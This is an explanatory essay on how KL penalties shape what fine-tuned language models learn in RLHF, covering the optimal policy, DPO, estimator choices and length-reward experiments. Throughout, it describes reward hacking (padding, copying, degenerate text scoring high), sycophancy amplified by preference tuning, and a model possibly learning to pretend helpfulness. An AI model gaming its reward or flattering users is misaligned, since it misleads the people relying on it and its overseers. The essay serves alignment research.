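# What a KL penalty makes a fine-tuned language model learn

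## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and what is claimed for it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to give the kind of answers they want. Much of this later training works by maximising a score. A model trained only to maximise a score can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of that stage of training.

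The penalty limits drift, but it is unclear whether it also affects what the model learns from the score. A penalised model might learn what makes an answer good, or just features that tend to accompany a high score, such as length.

### From human judgements to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the usual three-stage recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which they took a model they had pretrained on general text and trained it to reproduce summaries written by people, raising the probability of each successive token.

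Next, paid labellers read pairs of summaries and picked the better of each pair. The dataset that the team released holds 64,832 such comparisons. From them the researchers trained a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a post and its summary. Reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

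$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged.

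The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of summaries that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. This process uses the reward model far more often than it uses human judgments. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained on two million sampled texts but used at most 60,000 human labels to train the reward model.

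The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality that the developers care about but cannot measure two million times. In mathematics and coding, the proxy is often an automatic test, such as checking the final answer against a known solution. Either kind of proxy can be wrong, and raising the proxy reward without raising true quality is called reward hacking. Training on comparisons, whether through a reward model or directly, is called preference tuning.

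### KL divergence

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trained model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's probability. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the log of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

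Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 20% of the time and the trained model gives it 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38 nats. If the reference model had given A only 1% of the time, the divergence would be 2.09 nats. If the trained model instead stopped giving A, which the reference model gives 20% of the time, the divergence would be just 0.22 nats. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the divergence is large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference model puts little. It rises only mildly when the new model stops giving an answer.

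Swapping the two models in the example changes the divergence from 0.38 to 0.33 nats, so it is not a true distance. Practitioners still use "KL distance" for how far a model has moved, and a KL budget is the distance they allow. The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so a shift too small to notice at any one token can add up over a long answer.

### The objective and its optimum

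Training with the penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts $x$. The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The number β is the penalty strength, and it works as a price: at β = 0.1, each nat of drift costs a tenth of a point of reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

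This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The probability that $\pi^*$ gives an answer is the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward and divided by $Z(x)$, which only makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ is the best model, divide the objective by −β, which turns maximizing it into minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference", and the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the same formula as Bayesian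 inference.

Numbers make the tilt concrete. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, works out the case in which an answer either passes or fails. If the reference model passes with probability $q$, the optimum passes with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{c}q}{1-q+e^{c}q},$$

where $c$ is 1/β when a pass earns one point and a failure none. With β = 0.5, a pass rate of 20% becomes 65%, while a pass rate of 1% becomes only 7%. With β = 0.1, the 1% becomes 99.6%, and even a one-in-a-million success rises to about 2%. An answer to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero for any β. Rewards act only through their differences, so two answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model. And with β at zero the formula breaks down: the best a model can do is to put all its probability on the top-scoring answers, which is why *Controlling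 Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the penalty a prerequisite for an optimum that is not degenerate.

In practice, training may stop before it reaches $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward at each KL distance for a small model by sampling many texts from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their models' rewards were still well below this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. A theorem about $\pi^*$ therefore describes the policy that training approaches, and may not describe the finished model exactly.

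### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes straight out of the formula for the optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains the language model and no separate reward. DPO trains the model to fit it by minimising

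$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

over pairs in which labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Here $h(y)$ is the log ratio $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, the log of how many times likelier an answer has become. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

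The penalty strength β still appears in this loss. A 73% preference, which corresponds to a one-point lead, requires the two log ratios to differ by 10 nats at β = 0.1 but by only 2 nats at β = 0.5, so a larger β lets the model fit the same data while moving less. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO works on a fixed set of answers and never samples from the model during training, so the loss doesn't measure how far the model's new answers have drifted.

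### Where the penalty enters training

Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so in reinforcement learning the training code estimates the divergence from answers the model has just written. For each answer, it adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens under each of the two models and takes the difference, which gives the estimate $k_1 = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A popular alternative, $k_3 = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1 + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has the same average and usually varies less when the two models are close.

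PPO normally subtracts $k_1$ from the reward. GRPO, the algorithm that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead adds $k_3$ to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Both are meant to serve the objective above, but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that they produce different updates. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct update, in which the pull back toward the reference model grows with the log ratio. With $k_3$ in the loss, the pull is $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which never exceeds 1. For an answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 60%, the correct pull is 4.1 and GRPO's is 0.98. Putting $k_1$ in the loss is worse still, because the resulting update averages to zero and does not depend on the reference model, so it does not hold the model near the reference.

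In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried the combinations by training models with seven and eight billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Place | Correct update on average? | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | reward | yes | stable |
| $k_1$ | loss | no | instabilities |
| $k_3$ | reward | no | collapse |
| $k_3$ | loss | no | stable |

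The correct version also gave better models, both on mathematics and on tasks outside the training set.

Other settings vary as well. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. For some experiments they therefore set a target distance, 10 nats for one task and 6 for another, and had the code adjust β by at most 2% at a time to reach it. Liu and colleagues' method, ProRL, periodically resets the reference model during training. Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert writes in his textbook that most systems trained on human feedback use one as of 2026, but his lecture lists recent recipes for reasoning and for agents, among them GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have dropped it. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe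 but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several other groups that got better performance without a penalty, while *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites work in which a carefully designed penalty improved both reasoning and stability. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in how the penalty is implemented.

### Genuine and superficial features

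To describe what a model has learned from a reward, we need to distinguish genuine features of answers from superficial ones. A genuine feature is a property that raises an answer's true quality when it alone is changed. For example, correcting a wrong date improves an answer even if everything else stays the same. A superficial feature is correlated with high reward in the data, but changing it alone does not raise true quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes much the same distinction between "causal" and "spurious" attributes. It defines a causal attribute's effect using a counterfactual version of the same answer, in which that attribute has a different value and all outside influences are held fixed.

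The test is hard to carry out because one feature of a text can rarely be changed alone. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tidies up other things too. *RATE* (2024), which introduces a method for measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's score, gives an example. An answer that began with a vowel and contained typing errors scored −7.6. When the rewriter removed the opening vowel, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When it then put a vowel back at the start, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of errors, correctly shows that the vowel made no difference, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute the two-point rise to removing the vowel.

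Length is hard to classify as superficial or substantive. Padding a summary with empty sentences makes it longer and no better, so length by itself is superficial under the definition. But adding a missing fact also makes the summary longer, and the reader may need that fact. Stiennon and colleagues faced this problem even though they kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their tuned models wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones, and labellers rated them higher on every dimension, especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. Differences in length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over supervised training, and part of that third may have come from information that required a longer summary. With length held equal, labellers still preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones about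 65% of the time.

However, the reward model had its own bias towards longer summaries. The team had people improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also shortened the text. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a model to maximise this score can therefore reward extra length that people don't value.

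Copying raises the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers by reinforcement learning alone, with a KL penalty, and the models copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in those of news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 before tuning. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers suspected that some labellers had checked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward favoured copying partly for its own sake.

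### The reasons first given for the penalty

KL control is older than large language models. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on music and dialogue. They argued that it keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, since they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

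They showed that without the KL penalty, a model trained with a sentiment classifier as the reward gave nearly every sample prompt the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. With a separate bonus for variety, the output was still gibberish, now with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly", and it earned the same score. The KL penalty therefore helped by keeping the output close to the reference model's language, not only by keeping it varied.

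Stiennon and colleagues reduced the list to two purposes. The penalty encourages exploration and keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it prevents outputs too unlike those the reward model saw in training. Their evidence for the second purpose came from a series of summarisers trained against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Later accounts repeat these reasons with little change. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model in the range where the reward model is accurate and maintains diversity, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language quality near the reference model "is known to be reasonable".

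These claims don't cover which features a model learns. Text can be natural, varied and well within the reward model's experience, and still earn its score by being long. Fluent text can also be very bad, as a bug in the 2019 project showed. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training still kept the model close to natural language. The model was trained toward whatever labellers rated lowest, and it learned to answer every prompt with sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

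### Three views of what the penalty teaches

The common view is that the penalty steers a model toward genuine quality, because the tricks that exploit a reward lie further from the reference model than real improvements do. A more modest view is that the penalty only sets how far training goes, while the reward and the data determine which features the model picks up. A third view is that the penalty preserves natural wording and favours simple features but has little effect on what the words are used to do. In a version of this view, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty works sentence by sentence and does little to restrain a model's long-term plans.

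## The view that the penalty steers models toward genuine quality

The most direct support for this view comes from an experiment in which the reward did not measure quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why preference-tuned models write longer answers, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with a reward only for hitting a target length. Judges preferred its answers to those of the supervised model it started from, and the margin was wider with a KL penalty on all three datasets, though by only one percentage point on one of them.

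### Training for length alone

The reward for an answer $y$ was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|,$$

where $N$ is the target length in tokens. An answer of exactly $N$ tokens earns one point, an answer half as long earns half a point, and overshooting costs as much as falling short. The prompts came from three datasets: WebGPT (general questions that call for long answers), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations with an assistant). The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT and 120 on RLCD. One set of runs kept the project's usual penalty, with β at 0.04, and another set β to zero. As a baseline that needs no training, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest.

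A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared each method's answers with the supervised model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the average answer length and the share of comparisons won.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |
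| Length reward with penalty | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length reward without penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |

The penalised runs did about as well against the supervised model as ordinary training with a reward model, which won 58%, 58% and 63% of its comparisons. Length alone can't explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the penalised model wrote the shortest answers of the three methods and won most often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the difference, because repetitive padding adds a lot of KL, so a penalised model has to lengthen its answers by learning to write more descriptively.

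### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Padding is unlikely under the reference model.
2. Long answers full of description and detail are much likelier under it.
3. When two kinds of answer earn the same reward, the penalty favours the kind to which the reference model gives more probability.
4. Description and detail make an answer better.

The claim about equal rewards follows from the formula for the optimum. Suppose the reference model answers some prompt with a long, descriptive text 5% of the time, with a long, padded text 0.1% of the time, and otherwise briefly. Either kind of long answer earns 0.2 points more than a short one. At β = 0.04 the optimal model writes descriptive answers 87% of the time, padded ones 1.7% of the time and short ones 11% of the time. Without a penalty, any mixture of the two long kinds is optimal, so the result depends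 on the path training takes. The penalty does break the tie, in favour of whichever kind the reference model already writes more often.

But the ratio of descriptive to padded answers is still 50 to 1, as it was before training, because a reward that depends only on length can't change the mix of answers at any given length. The ideal penalised model therefore writes the reference model's own long answers more often, but at each length it is no more descriptive than the reference model was. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise a larger change, in which the model learns a better way of writing.

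Keeping the longest of eight samples has the same property, since it too draws on the supervised model's own long answers. It also keeps the KL divergence small. Selecting from eight can multiply an answer's probability by at most eight, so the divergence from the supervised model is at most ln 8, or 2.1 nats. The supervised model produces long answers fairly readily, since eight tries were enough to find one about 40% longer than average on WebGPT and twice as long on RLCD. Yet the judges showed little preference for them. If the trained model had reached its optimum, its advantage over this baseline could come only from a different spread of lengths. That is possible, because the longest of eight will sometimes be a rambling answer that overshoots any sensible target. The other possibility is that training stopped short of the optimum, at a model that had learned a more descriptive style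 along with the length. The hypothesis could be true in that case, but the reason would lie in how training proceeds, which the theory of the penalty does not explain.

How much padding adds to the KL penalty depends on the kind of padding. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on models that train on the majority vote among their own answers, proves that if a model departs from the reference at a fixed fraction of the positions in a text, and each departure adds at least some fixed amount to the penalty, the total penalty grows in proportion to the text's length. Gibberish departs from the reference in this way. In the WebGPT runs, each extra token below the target earned 1/156 of a point, which at β = 0.04 offsets the penalty on 0.16 nats of divergence. A token that the reference model would choose 1% of the time, and that the trained model chooses nearly always, adds 4.6 nats.

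Repetition incurs a smaller KL penalty, because once a sentence has appeared twice, a language model often gives a high probability to a third copy. The penalty per token therefore falls as the loop goes on, and the proof's assumption fails. Software for sampling text commonly includes a setting that discourages such loops by lowering the probability of tokens already in the text. Singhal and colleagues used this setting, at a strength of 1.2, when they generated answers for the judges. It may have hidden repetition that the models trained without the KL penalty had learned, or turned it into stranger text.

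More descriptive writing isn't always better, either. The paper includes sample answers from models tuned with ordinary reward models and a penalty. One question asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The supervised model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The tuned model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, but wrongly explained that the magnetic force between the two metals would drive them apart. Another question asked why we see "nothing" out of one closed eye but black when both are closed. The supervised model answered in two sentences, while the tuned model wrote a long paragraph that digressed into depth perception and attributed the blackness to the brain combining two images. Both long answers are fluent and free of repetition, so a penalty on unlikely text would do little to discourage them.

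### Other explanations for the result

A simpler explanation fits the length experiment equally well, namely that the penalty kept the model's prose from getting worse but did not teach it anything. Without a penalty, models drift into degenerate text, as Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model did. The penalised model may have kept the supervised model's ordinary prose and gained a little from being longer, while the unpenalised model gained from length but lost from its damaged prose.

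One could distinguish the two accounts by comparing the penalised model's answers with supervised answers of the same length. More detail per token in the penalised answers would support the hypothesis about descriptive writing. The paper and its appendices include no such comparison, no samples from the length-only models, and no measurement of how much padding increases the KL divergence, so the hypothesis remains a suggestion.

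The results support only part of the pattern. With 500 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about two percentage points. The penalty's advantage was three points on WebGPT and one on Stack, too little to distinguish from noise. Stack was also a poor test of the penalty. The supervised model's answers already averaged 203 tokens there, the researchers capped answers at 216 tokens in training and 256 in evaluation, and both versions ended up close to the cap.

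That leaves RLCD, where the advantage was 13 points and well beyond chance. The target length was 120 tokens. The unpenalised model averaged 163 and the penalised model 98, and answers of those lengths earn 0.64 and 0.82 points respectively. Removing the penalty seems to have made the model worse at hitting the target length, which was all that training rewarded. That looks more like an unstable run than a preference for padding over description. The gap was also smaller when the judges compared the length-trained models with a model tuned on the ordinary reward model. The penalised version won 48% of those comparisons and the unpenalised version 44%. The paper does not report a head-to-head comparison of the two versions.

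The use of simulated judges counts less against the view than one might expect. These judges tend to prefer longer answers, which Singhal and colleagues mention as a possible reason why training for length helps at all. But on WebGPT and RLCD the unpenalised answers were longer, so a bias toward length can only have narrowed the penalty's lead.

### The reference model as a prior

A more principled version of the view has nothing to do with length. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that training with the penalty amounts to updating the reference model on evidence. In Bayesian inference one starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence comes in, and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that possibility. After rescaling so that everything sums to one, the result is the posterior.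 The optimum has the same form:

$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{prior}}\;\times\;\underbrace{e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}.$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, then at β = 1 the evidence term equals that probability. The optimal model writes what the reference model would write, given that the reader finds it inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the probability is squared, as if two independent readers had both found the text inoffensive. As β approaches zero, the number of readers grows without limit, and the model's output concentrates on the texts with the highest reward.

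Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the model explores every possible text. Improving the reward or the exploration would therefore not solve the problem. They also argue that penalised training succeeds because it updates the model toward a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of penalised training.

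Success in this argument means fluent and varied text, which doesn't show that the penalty picks out genuine features. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that it does. They note that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can exploit its errors. In Bayesian terms, a biased reward is biased evidence, and the prior can weaken its effect but not correct the bias. If a reward model scores long answers half a point too high, then at β = 0.1 the update wrongly favours them by a factor of 148.

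The prior helps with quality only if the reference model contains information about quality that the reward lacks. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, doubted that this was the right way to think about the penalty. In an online discussion of the paper, he called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack". He argued that developers should try to capture what they care about in the reward and then optimise it, and that if they want ten varied answers, they should reward variety. He saw the penalty as useful in practice because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

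Korbak replied that web text might already be roughly in line with human preferences. The reward would then only have to change that distribution slightly, and the reward model would need to be accurate only on text resembling it. He argued that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. The evidence does call for caution, since labellers agreed with one another only 68% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' project and 72% in a later one at OpenAI. But the prior also calls for caution, because language models pick up offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty from their training data, as Korbak and colleagues note at the start of their own paper. A KL penalty preserves those habits along with the good ones wherever the reward fails to penalise them.

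### Conditioning a predictor

The view is most ambitious when it combines the Bayesian reading with a reference model that predicts the world well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a system that infers what kind of situation could have produced the text so far, then predicts what comes next. A prompt gives this predictor an observation to condition on. The paper's "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that training on human feedback does much the same thing. The tuned model still predicts text, but as if it had also observed that the text meets some criterion set by the reward.

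If the hypothesis holds, there is reason to hope for genuine quality, because text that scores well is evidence about its author. A model that infers a knowledgeable, careful author will predict knowledgeable, careful answers, including on matters the reward never covered, unlike a model that has only learned which phrases score well.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think a KL penalty would be effective in making it true, provided that the Bayesian theorem holds in practice. They also describe two ways it could fail. First, a predictor trained on human writing must contain machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and fine-tuning might repurpose that machinery so that the model pursues a goal itself. Second, the condition the reward imposes might be so complicated that a simple goal-seeking system is easier for fine-tuning to find. A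 KL penalty, or more pretraining mixed in with the fine-tuning, could help with the first problem by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

Even if the reference model is a perfect predictor, it is unclear which condition the reward has imposed on it. A model trained to be helpful might behave as if it had observed "This is a very helpful AI", but "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn just as much reward. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example with images. If people reward a model for beautiful pictures, it may learn to depict a more beautiful world, to match the tastes of those particular raters, or to imitate a flatterer who wants their approval. When several conditions earn equal reward in training, the penalty favors whichever is most likely under the reference model's prior, and that condition may not describe a sincere author.

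They suggest designing rewards with the theorem in mind. Developers could ask people for the probability that an answer has some property and use its logarithm as the reward, so that the update matches a condition people can state. They could also bound the reward to limit how far any update can go. At β = 0.1, however, a range of one point still lets the ratio between two answers' probabilities change by a factor of about 22,000. They concede, citing work by Leo Gao and colleagues, that an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training early. But they are concerned with how a model behaves in new situations, where two models with equal scores could differ.

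### Collapse at the optimum

After reinforcement learning, a model often settles on one successful kind of answer and neglects others that might be equally good, a failure known as mode collapse. For instance, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse even innocent requests. Hubinger and colleagues thought mode collapse shouldn't happen at the Bayesian optimum, so they saw it as a clear sign that tuned models depart from that optimum.

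GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the optimum is often collapsed itself. They divide the optimal probability of one answer by that of another, which removes the term $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

When β is low, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, one of the settings discussed, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by about 22,000. With an automatic test, all correct answers usually earn the same reward, so a correct solution that starts 100 times rarer than another stays 100 times rarer at any β. In these common settings, even training that works perfectly will therefore concentrate on one region of good answers.

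This result and the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the penalty "prevents mode collapse" are both correct, because they concern different kinds of collapse. The 2025 proof shows that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. That probability could be as low as one in a billion, so in practice nobody would see the answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, with the penalty only counteracting it. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more and the penalty is no longer needed to counteract collapse.

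GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective but change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, adds a bonus to the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely writes. The bonus is just large enough to make these answers as likely at the optimum as a good answer that the reference model often writes. For the solution that starts out 100 times rarer, the bonus at β = 0.1 is 0.1·ln 100, or 0.46 points. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

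The ratio formula also gives the exact reward advantage a superficial feature needs to offset its lower probability under the reference model. In the earlier example, descriptive answers were 50 times more likely than padded ones under the reference model, and equal rewards preserved that ratio. If the reward model instead scores padded answers slightly higher, an advantage of 0.16 points is enough to make them as common as descriptive ones at β = 0.04, and 0.004 points is enough at β = 0.001.

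## The view that the penalty only sets how far training goes

On this view, the reward and the reference model together determine which features a model picks up, and the penalty strength β determines only how large the change is. Common descriptions of the penalty lean this way. Lambert describes β as controlling how freely training can optimise for reward, and writes that much research on human feedback concerns how to spend a KL budget. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a system for training reasoning models, also treats the penalty as a limit on distance. It omits the penalty as unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer, is expected to move far from its starting point.

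### How the optimum changes a feature

The theoretical case starts from the formula for the optimum. Let $f(y)$ be any measurable property of an answer, such as its length, or a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The optimal model reweights the reference model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the average of $f$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,f\,e^{r/\beta}\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,e^{r/\beta}\,]}.$$

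When the penalty is strong, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Substituting this and dropping all terms smaller than $1/\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, r)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is positive when the reference model's answers with more of the feature tend to earn more reward. It does not depend on β. If the covariance with reward is five times as large for length as for politeness, length changes five times as much, and a stronger penalty shrinks both changes by the same factor.

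Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this argument to explain why preference tuning often makes models readier to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also prove an exact version, which holds at any penalty strength:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(f,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

They conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias toward agreement but cannot create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. Their remedy is therefore to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

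How much a feature changes also depends on the reference model, because the covariance is taken over its answers. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the reference model's answers that have it. This product is 0.25 when half of the answers have the feature and about 0.01 when 1% do, so training with a strong penalty hardly changes how often a feature appears if the reference model's answers almost never have it.

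A feature can also change without being rewarded. If training rewards only length, and the reference model's longer answers tend to be more informative, the fine-tuned model's answers also become more informative. This effect could have improved the answers in the length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues at any penalty strength.

### An example with correctness and length

Suppose the reward is the sum of a score for correctness, the genuine feature, and a score for length, the superficial one. A correct answer earns one point, and length earns one point per standard deviation above the average. The reference model is correct 30% of the time, and the length of its answers follows a bell curve and is independent of correctness.

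The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exactly $e^{1/\beta}$ and shifts the average length by exactly $1/\beta$ standard deviations.

| Penalty strength | Correct answers | Increase in length | Length's share of the reward gain | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 35.5% | 0.25 s.d. | 82% | 0.04 nats |
| β = 1 | 54% | 1 s.d. | 81% | 0.62 nats |
| β = 0.25 | 96% | 4 s.d. | 86% | 9.0 nats |

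Raising β from 1 to 4 removes about three quarters of the changes in both length and correctness. The balance between them stays almost the same, with length's share rising slightly. Length dominates because it varies more among the reference model's answers, with a variance of 1 against 0.21 for correctness. Changing the reward shifts the balance far more. If each standard deviation of length earned 0.2 points instead of 1, length's share of the gain at β = 4 would drop to 15%.

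In the table, the KL distance also shrinks faster than the reward gain. Raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the distance by a factor of 16 but the gain only by a factor of four, from 1.24 points to 0.30. For small changes, the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL distance.

### When β changes the mix as well

The approximation fails when the penalty is weak. In the example, correctness can't rise above 100% but length can keep growing, so length's share of the gain rises once most answers are correct.

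Rare answers with very high rewards cause a larger departure. Shapira and colleagues point out that they can reverse the direction of a change as the penalty weakens. Suppose a reference model corrects a user's mistake half the time and goes along with it the other half. Every correction earns 1 point. Answers that go along with the mistake earn 0.5 points, except for one in a hundred that flatters the user so well that the reward model gives it 3. Corrections earn more on average, and at β = 1 agreement with the mistake falls from 50% to 40%. At β = 0.25, the few flattering answers dominate and agreement rises to 97%. The choice between these two settings therefore determines whether training makes the model more honest or very sycophantic.

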